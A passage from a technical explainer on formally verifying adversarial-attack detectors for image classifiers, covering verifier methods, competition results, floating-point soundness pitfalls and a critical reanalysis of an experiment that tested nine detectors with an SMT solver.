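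This method looks for the minimum of a single number, but a missed attack must both fool the classifier and avoid a flag from the detector. A joint query can combine these conditions by minimizing the larger of two values, the true class's lead over a wrong class and the detector's score. If the larger value is positive for every image within the budget, then for each image either the true class outscores that wrong class or the detector flags the image. Computing the maximum takes only one more ReLU, since max(s, t) = t + ReLU(s − t).

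The method also needs to use the constraint that each split adds, which it does through a second set of numbers, β. In the toy example's harder case, A's lead is s = 2 − x₁ − 3x₂ and the detector's score is t = x₁ + x₂ − 1.1. On one side of the split on the extra ReLU, s ≥ t, so s is the larger value. Without this constraint, s can fall to −0.06, which is too low for the proof. Since s − t ≥ 0 on this side, subtracting β(s − t) from s gives a valid lower bound for any β ≥ 0. With β = ½, the bound is (s + t)/2 = 0.45 − x₂, which is at least 0.01. The other side works in the same way, which completes the proof.

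Wang and colleagues run many such calculations in parallel on graphics processors. Their method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming. It is also complete, because no approximation remains once the verifier has split every unsettled ReLU.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on this work, won the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report. The second-place verifier, vibecheck, also combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Its team built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, is closer to Reluplex and learns from contradictions as SMT solvers do.

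When an attack exists, the order in which a verifier explores the cases affects how long it takes, because it can stop at the first attack it finds. In *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with the cases that look most likely to contain a counterexample. This made verification up to 15 times faster on MNIST and up to 25 times faster on CIFAR-10. The speedup should help most with weak detectors, which miss attacks near many images.

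### Which detectors fit

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers can solve a query exactly when the network and the conditions on its inputs and outputs are all piecewise linear. Wu and colleagues list the functions that Marabou treats exactly, including ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign and rounding. It can only approximate sigmoid, softmax and products of two variables. Applied to the detectors described so far, this gives roughly the following:

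| Detector | How it fits |
|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Exactly, with one inequality |
| ReLU network | Exactly |
| Abstain class | Exactly; the winning wrong class must also outscore the abstain output |
| Limit on the ratio of the two highest confidences | Exactly, after rewriting |
| Minimum softmax probability for the chosen label | By approximation |
| Radial-basis SVM or density estimate | Usually by approximation, with one term per stored example |
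| Randomised test | Only for fixed random choices |
| Detector that runs an optimisation | One or more extra network passes per step |

Some rules that look nonlinear are equivalent to linear conditions. For example, SafetyNet's second rule limits the second-highest confidence to a quarter of the highest. If these confidences are softmax probabilities, their ratio depends only on the margin between the two scores, so the rule rejects any image with a margin below ln 4, or about 1.39. A detector that applies a sigmoid to its final score also causes no difficulty, because a threshold on the resulting probability is equivalent to a threshold on the score.

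A radial-basis SVM, the kind in SafetyNet, needs one exponential for each stored example, and a density estimate can likewise involve thousands. A verifier can enclose each curve between straight lines, and any proof it then finds is still valid. However, the gaps between the lines and the curves add up over thousands of terms, so the verifier may often fail to reach an answer. Splitting helps less than it does with a ReLU, because each piece of the curve is still curved and still has to be approximated. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, reduce the problem by calculating in advance good places to split each curve, and their method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

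SafetyNet's main detector could in principle be encoded exactly, because it compares codes of zeros and ones. The number of places where two codes differ is a whole number, so each exponential can take only finitely many values. However, every stored code would add its own set of cases to the encoding. Joosse replaced this detector with a linear SVM that takes the ReLU values directly as input. The linear SVM is easy to verify, but its results are weak evidence of how well SafetyNet itself would do.

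A randomised detector can give different answers for the same image, so "the detector accepts" is not a fixed condition. A verifier can fix the random choices, for example by encoding 20 copies of the network with different units switched off. The proof then covers only those 20 copies, not the new ones the detector draws when it runs. The designers could make the detector reuse the same 20 copies, but an attacker with perfect knowledge would know them too.

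Detectors that run an optimisation are probably the hardest to encode. One detector that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020 counts how many steps an attack needs to change an image's label. Each step depends on the classifier's gradient at the image from the previous step, so the verifier would have to encode a forward and a backward pass for every step. For Joosse's small classifier, ten steps would require at least 320 ReLUs instead of 32, and the worst case would grow from 2³² combinations of ReLU states to at least 2³²⁰.

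## What does a verifier's verdict establish that an attack cannot?

A successful attack proves that a detector has a weakness, but a failed one proves nothing. Only one kind of verdict rules out both known and unknown attacks:

| Outcome for one image and budget | What follows |
|---|---|
| An attack succeeds | A missed attack exists |
| An attack fails | Nothing for certain |
| A verifier returns a counterexample | A missed attack exists |
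| A sound verifier returns a proof | No missed attack exists |
| An incomplete verifier returns "unknown" | Nothing for certain |
| A complete verifier runs out of time | Nothing for certain |

Even a thorough search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. SobolBox, one of the tools in the competition that Ladner and colleagues report, samples the allowed inputs, improves the most promising samples by optimisation, and declares that a property holds if the outputs it found stay clear of a violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox answered all 60 queries correctly on a benchmark of aircraft-taxiing controllers with four inputs each. On a benchmark of image generators with five inputs, it answered 19 queries correctly and two incorrectly. A network that takes an image as input has hundreds or thousands of inputs, so a search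 is far more likely to miss a violation.

An "unknown" verdict often results from a loose estimate. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) tests whether a digit classifier keeps its label when its weights change slightly, as they do when rounded to save memory. For changes of up to 0.2% of the range of weights in one layer, its method proved the label safe for 69 of 100 images, while an older method did so for 13. If both methods are sound, the older one returned "unknown" for at least 56 images that were in fact safe.

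Tumlin and colleagues also offer a probabilistic mode for networks that are too large for exact analysis. It samples the allowed inputs and gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Such a guarantee suits random disturbances better than attackers, as the two-pixel example from the previous section shows. With a budget of 0.16, missed attacks fill only about 0.1% of the allowed region. It would be true to say that 99.8% of the region is safe, and 1,000 random samples would have more than one chance in three of including no missed attack. But an attacker who follows gradients does not sample at random and needs to find only one point in that 0.1%.

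### Measuring an attack against the exact answer

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* compares an attack with the best possible attack. The researchers trained a three-layer MNIST classifier with 24 hidden units in each layer and 97% accuracy. For each of ten test images, they looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier label it as each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 90 cases.

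For each case, the attack of Carlini and Wagner supplied a first adversarial example. The researchers then asked Reluplex whether a closer one existed and narrowed the range by binary search until it was less than 0.001 wide. If the attack's example was 0.042 away, this took about six queries. They repeated the experiment with the L1 distance, and with a second copy of the network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the designer trains a classifier on attacks against itself. The averages below cover only the cases that Reluplex finished:

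| Network and distance | Cases finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

For L∞, the attack did well on average, with the exact minimum about 12% smaller than the distance it found, but some gaps were much larger. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact minimum was between 21% and 47% smaller, depending on the target digit. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example, and the attack settled on a more distant one. Starting with random steps did not help much. A small step in the right direction did, but the researchers knew that direction only because Reluplex had already found the nearest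 example.

The experiment also tested adversarial training. On the 35 L∞ cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean distance found by the attack rose similarly, from 0.042 to 0.18, but the attack could not show whether adversarial examples had moved further away or had only become harder to find, as with many broken defences. Reluplex's exact minimum distances show that the nearest examples did move further away on average in these 35 cases, and no future attack can find closer ones.

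Adversarial training reduced robustness in 7 of the 35 cases, where the minimum distance fell by an average of 12.8%. A designer who looked only at the average over all 35 cases would miss this.

The sample supports only limited conclusions about other images. The 90 cases come from ten images, and when the attack did badly on one target digit for an image, it often did badly on the others, so the cases are not independent. On the ordinary network, the attack's mean distance was also lower for the cases that finished (0.042) than over all 90 (0.063), which implies a mean of about 0.078 for the unfinished ones. Reluplex therefore mostly finished the cases where an adversarial example was close by, and the factor of 4.2 might not hold for the rest.

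The paper also argues that a defence that fails on large datasets will probably fail on small ones too, so a proof on a small network gives some reason to trust the defence on a larger one. This seems too optimistic for detectors, since several of those described earlier held up on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. A proof on MNIST does show that the defence resists more than the attacks its designers tried.

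The same search, run on a joint query for a classifier and its detector, would measure exactly how much more the detector forces an attacker to change the image. Carlini and Wagner could only estimate this difference from the attacks they had.

### How far a proof reaches

A proof covers one image, one distance and one budget, for one fixed set of weights. If the designer retrains the detector, the old proofs no longer apply.

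A proof at a budget of 0.002 also holds at every smaller budget, and a counterexample at 0.002 is also valid at every larger one. Neither result necessarily carries over in the other direction.

A proof can also carry over from one distance measure to another. For a 784-pixel image, a proof for an L2 budget of 0.056 also covers an L∞ budget of 0.002, but a proof for that L∞ budget covers L2 changes only up to 0.002.

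Neither proof covers a rotated image or a moved camera. A verifier can handle such changes if someone first works out which pixel values they can produce. One benchmark in the 2026 competition does this for small camera movements in a room, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 queries. However, the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, much less than a real camera would move.

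To draw conclusions about images in general, the user has to treat the verified images as a sample. Suppose a verifier proves that a detector misses no attack near any of 200 randomly chosen images, the number Joosse used. If 1.5% of all images had a missed attack nearby, a random sample of 200 would include none of them with probability 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a larger share would make this even less likely. The user can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below about 1.5%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of images, so it falls to 0.15% with 2,000 images.

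If an attack fails on all 200 images, the same calculation limits only the share of images on which *that attack* succeeds, not the share that have a missed attack nearby. This is probably the clearest practical difference between the two kinds of test, since both produce the same "0 out of 200".

Even a few timeouts weaken the result considerably. If the verifier proves 190 cases and runs out of time on ten, all ten might have a missed attack nearby, so the upper limit rises from 1.5% to about 8%. Dropping the ten and reporting "0 out of 190" would be misleading, because the queries that time out tend to be the hard ones, not a random sample.

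The limit also assumes that the images in use come from the same source as the sample, but an attacker may choose the starting image. If 1% of images have a missed attack nearby, an attacker with 1,000 photographs has about ten suitable ones, and can try them all if the system allows it.

### How a proof can be wrong

A false proof is harder to spot than a false counterexample. It may come from a bug, or from a difference between the network the verifier analysed and the program that runs in practice.

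The second problem arises because verifiers usually model arithmetic on real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0. In 64-bit arithmetic it is 1. The order of the operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack on verifiers. They added a neuron that computes such a sum to an MNIST classifier, and used its output to switch on hidden behaviour that changes the label. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic, while another was accurate in 32-bit and inaccurate in 64-bit. They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test images. They tested each configuration on the version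 that misbehaves at the precision the verifier does not use. None of the ten configurations reliably detected the hidden behaviour.

Three more networks reacted to the order of additions. Libraries choose this order for speed, and it can depend on the hardware or on how many images the computer processes at once. With the same software on the same graphics processor, the accuracy of one network rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when images arrived in batches of ten instead of one at a time. The results against the verifiers were mixed:

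| Network | Configurations that missed the hidden behaviour | Behaviour appeared in the tested environments |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to precision | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| First order-based network | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| Second order-based network | 6 of 10 | Yes |
| Third order-based network | 10 of 10 | No |

Szász and colleagues argue that the third network should still count against the verifiers, because some possible order would trigger it. That is fair if a guarantee claims to cover every environment, but the third network is weaker evidence of a practical danger than the precision result.

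How much this matters for a detector depends on who built it. Anyone who supplies a network to others could plant such behaviour and then present a valid proof about the real-number version. An honest designer faces only ordinary rounding errors, which are usually tiny and matter when a score is very close to a threshold. That designer can use the verifier to check a slightly stronger property, for example that the detector's score exceeds its threshold by at least 0.001. This margin would not help against a planted switch, which can change the output by any amount.

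Better remedies exist, but they restrict how the network runs. Szász and colleagues show that a simple method of bounding outputs is sound for the deployed network if the computer always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. They also point to fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. Tumlin and colleagues can account for rounded weights but do not yet model fixed-point calculations.

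### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers have bugs, and it is hard to find out how often they give false proofs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers usually do not know the correct answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150 points.

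A tool is penalized for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof earns 10 points. This may have happened in the 2026 results. On 200 queries about vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, α,β-CROWN proved 123, while ACT, another tool, reported proofs for all 200. ACT may be good at transformers, though it did much worse than α,β-CROWN on most other image benchmarks. But the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack found an adversarial example, and they warn that the remaining queries may not expose unsound tools.

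Some benchmarks avoid the problem by building networks whose correct answers are known. One encodes 100 logic puzzles as ReLU networks, half with a solution and half without. Another, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples where attacks such as PGD are unlikely to find them. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, on SoundnessBench. CORA, another verifier, gave one and SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, gave 14, all on the logic puzzles. These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. None of the three tools gave an incorrect answer on the ordinary benchmarks, which suggests that some mistakes go undetected there.

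*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds networks that are robust by design. One design begins with a layer that computes t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b) for each input x. Between a and b both ReLUs are zero, so the result is always t. If the attacker's budget keeps every input between its a and b, the rest of the network receives the same values whatever the attacker does. The label therefore cannot change, however large and complicated the tester makes the rest of the network.

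In a test of five verifiers on 225 robust cases, several reported violations that did not exist. Most of these errors came from numerical tolerances, for instance when the budget was 99.9% of the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A separate test on networks that were not robust found a more serious bug, which made a popular verifier return false proofs. The developers have since fixed this bug, which affected conditions joined by "or". Queries about missed attacks also have this form, unless the user makes a separate copy of the query for each wrong class, as Joosse did.

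The competition's earlier rules also accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could be right under the rules. Since 2026, the altered input has to satisfy its conditions exactly. If the network's outputs miss their conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against another tool that returned a proof.

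Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require verifiers to write out their proofs. A separate, much simpler program could then check each step. This would catch bugs in the search, but not a mismatch between real-number and floating-point arithmetic.

### What size of network can verifiers handle?

In 2017, Reluplex struggled with a network of under 100 hidden units. Current verifiers handle far larger ones. α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, had also won the competition in 2025, when the main track had 16 benchmarks instead of 24. These are its 2026 results on several image benchmarks:

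| Images | Network | Average time limit | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | Convolutional, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) | Convolutional, 3.6 million parameters | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-10, budget 1/255 | Vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
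| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, budgets 1/255 to 8/255 | Convolutional, trained to be easy to verify | 6 minutes | 38 of 60 |
| ImageNet | VGG16, 138 million parameters | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic signs | Binarised, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 queries let the attacker change only a single pixel, so most of the network's ReLUs stay either active or inactive. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 but were much harder to verify, because they contain functions that a verifier can only approximate. Difficulty also depends on how the queries were selected. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that a simple method could already verify, so a random sample would probably be easier.

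All 36 answers on the 45 traffic-sign queries were counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the queries. The traffic-sign networks reduce many of their internal values to one of two numbers, much as SafetyNet does before comparing codes. The result may only mean that these networks are not robust, but it is not encouraging for detectors like SafetyNet.

The fourth row comes from a larger experiment that gives a better idea of what a user could expect. The benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 queries timed out. These are the four CIFAR-10 networks:

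| Budget | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Proved correct within the budget | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

More than 16 minutes of computing per image was not enough to determine whether the standard or the wide network is more robust at 2/255. The standard network seems more robust, but if every image that timed out is safe, the true figures are about 73% for the standard network and 75% for the wide one.

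This suggests that Joosse's systems, with 32 to 96 ReLUs, are tiny by current standards. Current verifiers can probably handle a small detector attached to a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier at perturbation budgets such as 2/255, if the detector consists of linear layers and ReLUs. At up to 100 seconds per query, one GPU would need at most about 11 hours to check 200 images for both missed attacks and false alarms.

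This estimate calls for caution because none of the benchmark descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce pairs a classifier with an attack detector, and because a joint query can be harder than its size suggests. For example, one family of networks from Troxell and colleagues contains pairs of ReLUs that receive the same value plus different constants, so the first is never smaller than the second. A verifier that estimates the two separately loses this relationship and cannot rule out violations that are impossible. The five verifiers each solved between 31 and 36 of the 46 cases. A classifier and a detector that take their input from the same hidden layer are linked in a similar way.

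The other reason is that people want detectors mainly for classifiers that are not robust. Many proofs in the competition succeed because no adversarial example exists within the budget. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has many adversarial examples within 8/255 of its images, so the verifier would have to prove that the detector flags every one of them. Networks without robust training also seem harder to analyse. In the 2017 experiment, Reluplex finished far fewer cases on the ordinary network than on the adversarially trained one. The researchers could not explain the gap. They checked whether the adversarially trained network switched fewer ReLUs on or off between the original image and the adversarial example, but found no significant difference.

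Showing that a detector is weak takes much less work than proving that it is robust, because a single counterexample is enough. On large networks, a verifier is therefore more likely to find a counterexample for a bad detector than to prove that a good one is robust.

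## What did a solver find when it tested nine detectors?

In 2021 Joosse used an SMT solver to test nine detectors, querying each one jointly with its classifier. This was apparently the first such test of attack detectors. For the two detectors that did best against an ordinary attack, the solver found an attack they missed near every image it checked. Joosse concluded that the detectors had overfitted to the attack they were trained on. A simpler explanation fits the numbers at least as well, and one of the numbers is almost certainly wrong.

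### The experiment

The classifier is a small network that recognizes digits, with one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs. Joosse added a random value between 0 and 0.2 to every pixel of the MNIST images so that no detector could rely on their exactly black borders, as an earlier detector had. The classifier was 95.7% accurate on the noisy test images.

The detectors were of three kinds: a linear SVM, a small network with one hidden layer of ten ReLUs, and a larger network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each. Joosse trained one detector of each kind on the raw image, one on the classifier's hidden layer and one on its ten output scores.

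Joosse created the training and test data by attacking the MNIST images with FGSM at an L∞ budget of 0.1 and keeping those that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. This left 58,408 pairs of clean and attacked images for training and 9,540 pairs for testing. The classifier labels about 9,570 of the 10,000 test images correctly, so FGSM fooled it on nearly all of those.

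Joosse then tested each detector in two ways. The first was the usual confusion matrix, computed on the 9,540 test pairs. For the second, Joosse picked 200 test images at random, the same 200 for every detector, and used Marabou to search within an L∞ distance of 0.002 of each image. Joosse's two metrics are the share of these 200 images with a missed attack nearby and the share with a false alarm nearby.

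Joosse chose a budget of 0.002 partly because larger budgets slowed the solver down, and partly because many images already had a missed attack or a false alarm within that distance. Marabou finished every query within a minute, so the results include no timeouts.

### The results

The table gives the results for all nine detectors, with the two solver metrics as counts out of 200.

| Detector | Reads | Test accuracy | FGSM attacks missed (of 9,540) | Clean images flagged (of 9,540) | Near a missed attack (of 200) | Near a false alarm (of 200) |
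|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Image | 0.8926 | 1,132 | 917 | 192 | 49 |
| Linear SVM | Hidden layer | 0.6992 | 3,249 | 2,491 | 116 | 95 |
| Linear SVM | Output scores | 0.6219 | 3,384 | 3,831 | 175 | 38 |
| Small network | Image | 0.9983 | 33 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Small network | Hidden layer | 0.9456 | 614 | 424 | 193 | 16 |
| Small network | Output scores | 0.8772 | 1,086 | 1,257 | 183 | 34 |
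| Larger network | Image | 0.9999 | 2 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Larger network | Hidden layer | 0.9785 | 222 | 189 | 196 | 7 |
| Larger network | Output scores | 0.9295 | 569 | 776 | 192 | 16 |

The larger network that reads the image misclassified two of 19,080 test images, but the solver found a missed attack within 0.002 of each of the 200 images it checked. It found no false alarms near any of them. The SVM that reads the hidden layer missed a third of the FGSM attacks, yet the solver found missed attacks near far fewer images for this detector than for any other.

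The same reversal appears across the nine detectors: those that missed fewer FGSM attacks tended to have more images near a missed attack. The correlation between the two counts is −0.804. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and −1 that one falls in a straight line as the other rises.) For false alarms, the two tests roughly agree, with a correlation of 0.673.

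Joosse attributes these results to the detectors overfitting to FGSM. As they became better at recognising FGSM's images, they became worse at recognising the other adversarial examples that a solver can find. The larger network has the most parameters and the SVM the fewest, which would explain why the larger network did worst on missed attacks and the SVM did best. Joosse recommends training detectors on a variety of attacks and not giving them too many parameters. Info Support, the software company that hosted the project, draws the same conclusion in a public summary.

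This is a reasonable first guess, because many detectors have failed against attacks they were not trained on, but the two tests differ in more than the attack method.

### Changes fifty times smaller

The detectors learned to recognise changes of 0.1 per pixel, but the solver searched for changes of at most 0.002. Suppose a linear detector scores clean images at about −5 and FGSM images at about +5, and flags anything above zero. The FGSM change raises the score by about 10, so the same change at a fiftieth of the size raises it by about 0.2, to −4.8, and the detector accepts the image. The more clearly a detector separates clean images from FGSM images, the less likely a tiny change is to push an image's score over the threshold.

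Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, found this effect with a single attack method. They trained a detector on CIFAR-10 images that they had attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.03, then varied the budget:

| FGSM budget | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% |

Reducing the change to a third of its original size made the detector useless, even though the attack method stayed the same. Gong and colleagues report similar results on MNIST. Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on large changes generally did badly on small ones, while those trained on small changes did reasonably well on large ones.

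The noise in Joosse's images makes small changes even harder to detect. A change of 0.002 in every pixel has an L2 length of 0.056, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.058 in any given direction. With this noise, even a linear detector designed for the exact pattern of the change could reach only about 69% accuracy on an equal mix of clean and altered images. At 0.1 per pixel, the change is about 49 standard deviations long, so the noise would not prevent such a detector from finding it.

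Detectors can overfit to the attack method they were trained on. In the experiments of Gong and colleagues, a detector trained on FGSM did badly against JSMA, which changes one pixel at a time, and vice versa. A detector trained on both caught more than 99% of each. But Joosse's experiment changed both the method and the size of the attack, so we can't tell which was responsible for the result. Running FGSM at a budget of 0.002 against the same nine detectors would help separate the two. If the detectors miss those images too, the size of the change is probably enough to explain the result.

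### The classifier's share of the blame

An attack is missed only when the classifier and the detector both make a mistake. All nine setups share one classifier and the same 200 images, so the two scores of 200 out of 200 mean that the classifier makes a mistake within 0.002 of every image, and a system with no detector would get the same score.

The solver proved that the SVM that uses the hidden layer as input catches every attack within 0.002 of 84 of the images, all of which have adversarial examples nearby. However, the same detector flags 26% of clean images, and some of the 84 are probably images it would flag even without an attack, which makes the result less impressive.

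The metric also counts an unaltered image as a missed attack, at a distance of zero, if the classifier mislabels it and the detector accepts it. Joosse drew the 200 images from the whole test set, so the classifier probably mislabels about nine of them even without any alteration.

With a classifier this fragile, no realistic detector can do well on both metrics. Each of the roughly 191 images that the classifier labels correctly when clean has a misclassified image within 0.002 of it, and the label changes somewhere on the straight line between the two. A detector that misses no attacks has to flag the images just past that point. Because its score changes gradually along the line, it will almost always flag some images just before that point too, and these are false alarms because the classifier still labels them correctly. The detector can avoid this only if its threshold coincides exactly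 with the classifier's boundary. The two-pixel detector used earlier to illustrate the encoding had the same problem at a budget of 0.14, where it missed no attacks but raised a false alarm.

Nearly all of the 191 images must therefore count against the detector on at least one of the two metrics. The two counts add up to between 200 and 241 in every row of the table. Their correlation is −0.91, as one would expect if both mostly reflect how readily a detector flags inputs.

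This is enough to explain the reversal without overfitting. A detector that separates FGSM images well from clean ones raises few false alarms near clean images. For example, the larger network that reads the hidden layer has a false alarm near only seven images. It must therefore have a missed attack near at least about 184 images, whichever attacks Joosse trained it on, and the solver found one near 196.

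Every detector had more images near a missed attack than near a false alarm, although the confusion matrices did not always show more missed attacks. The count of missed attacks was bound to be high because every image already had a classifier error nearby and most of the detectors flag very little within 0.002. The higher count therefore doesn't establish that the detectors are more prone to missing attacks than to raising false alarms, which Joosse suggested as a possibility.

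### Is the classifier really that fragile?

An error within 0.002 of every image is surprising. On another small MNIST network, with 97% accuracy, *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* measured a mean minimum distance of about 0.04, roughly 20 times as far. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.04 averages searches that each targeted one particular wrong digit, and the nearest error of any kind is closer than that. But this difference seems unlikely to account for a factor of 20, and the thesis does not discuss the gap.

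The classifier's accuracy on noisy images gives another rough check. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a classifier with a flat boundary. If random noise with standard deviation σ causes errors on a share μ of noisy copies of an image, the boundary lies at an L2 distance of

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

from that image, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, for example, the distance is 0.23. Ford and colleagues tested several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that for most images the nearest error an attack could find was about as far away as this formula predicts.

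Joosse's noise has a standard deviation of 0.058, and the classifier gets 4.3% of noisy images wrong. If that error rate applied equally to every digit, the formula would put the boundary about 0.10 away, but changing each pixel by up to 0.002 moves an image at most 0.056. Although some noisy images fall closer to the boundary than others, a single flat boundary would leave at most about 23% of images with an error within 0.056. Separate boundaries for the nine wrong digits might double that share, which is still far below 100%.

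This check is only suggestive, because Ford and colleagues compared the formula with networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, not MNIST, and a real boundary is not flat. But they also found that training on noisy images tends to move errors further away, and Joosse's classifier was trained on noisy images.

Two likely explanations are that the classifier is unusually fragile or that the queries did not represent the network correctly. The thesis shows a "6" that becomes a "7" after a change of 0.002, but it does not report running the solver's counterexamples through the trained network. Doing so takes a fraction of a second per image and would show whether the classifier and the detector behave as the solver's results indicate.

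The table gives reason to suspect a fault in the result for the SVM that uses the output scores. This detector flagged 40% of the clean test images. A flagged clean image with the correct label is already a false alarm at distance zero, so the solver should have found a false alarm near at least about 77 of the 200 images. It found one near only 38. A random sample of 200 would produce a count this low less than once in a million tries. The other eight detectors pass this check.

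Joosse noticed that this SVM was an outlier but did not explain why. The cause may be an error in the query for this detector. As described in the thesis, the query applies the SVM to the output layer's values after a ReLU, but the classifier has no ReLU there, and Joosse writes elsewhere that these variables do not exist. The error could be only in the thesis's notation, or it could also have been in the program.

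Leaving this row out does not make the traditional test reliable. The correlation for false alarms rises to 0.96, much better than Joosse reported, but the correlation for missed attacks falls to −0.96, even worse than reported.

A fault in one detector's query does not show that the classifier's encoding was also wrong. The results rule out at least one simple mistake, though a subtler one is still possible. If the queries had omitted the condition that the classifier must be wrong, any image the detector accepts would have counted as a missed attack. The SVM that reads the hidden layer accepts about 74% of clean images, so the solver would have reported missed attacks near at least about 140 of the 200 images, but it reported 116.

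Neither the thesis nor Info Support's summary links to the code, and no replication seems to have been published. Someone with a similar classifier could start testing it for the same fragility without a solver by running FGSM or PGD at a budget of 0.002. Fooling the classifier on most images would confirm that it is fragile, but if the attack fails on most of them, a verifier is still needed to find out.

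### A better experiment

Joosse lists several limits of the study. It used only MNIST, one small classifier, one attack for training, one distance and one budget. The detectors were simplified versions of published ones, and the networks among them lacked the training that Metzen and colleagues had used to resist adaptive attacks. Joosse also notes that an adversarial example within 0.002 may be hard for an attacker to find, depending on what the attacker knows about the network and how much computing power the attacker has.

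The most important change would be to use the same budget for training and the search. It should be a budget at which the classifier makes mistakes near some images but not all, so that there are attacks to catch but the detector can still do well on both metrics.

To find such a budget, one could measure each image's distance to the classifier's nearest error. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 MNIST networks in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. For each image, they searched for the largest budget at which a verifier can prove that the label stays correct, among values from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Running two queries at a time, they needed about 12 queries and just under two hours per image on average. They have published their software, VERONA, which works with several verifiers. It was built for classifiers, so someone would have to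 extend it to joint queries with a detector.

The results should also include the classifier's own errors. Suppose attacks within the budget can fool the classifier on 80 of 200 images, and the detector misses an attack near 20 of those 80. Reporting only "20 of 200" makes the detector look better than it is, because 120 of the images had no attack to detect. It is more useful to report that the detector caught every attack near 60 of the 80 images that had one. Images that the classifier mislabels when clean should have a separate count.

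False alarms need a different rule. If flagging an altered image that the classifier still labels correctly counts as a false alarm at the full attack budget, even an excellent detector will score badly wherever the classifier is fragile. The evaluation could instead count only flagged clean images as false alarms. If ordinary camera noise matters, the solver could search for false alarms within a much smaller budget that matches such noise, and use the full budget only for missed attacks.

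The detectors should also train on stronger and more varied attacks than FGSM, including at least PGD at several budgets. Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on attacks that target the classifier and the detector together, generating new ones as the detector learned. On CIFAR-10, such attacks reduced an ordinary detector to little better than guessing, while the specially trained one stayed above 70% accuracy. More recently, *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, 2025) trains a detector on a broad range of noise patterns meant to cover attacks it has never seen.

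Finally, each detector should be tested on its training attack at the same budget that the solver searches. If a detector catches nearly all FGSM images at that budget and raises few false alarms on clean images, but the solver still finds missed attacks near most images, then the size of the change can't be the reason for the misses. That result would be good evidence for Joosse's explanation.

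## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying correctly despite it?

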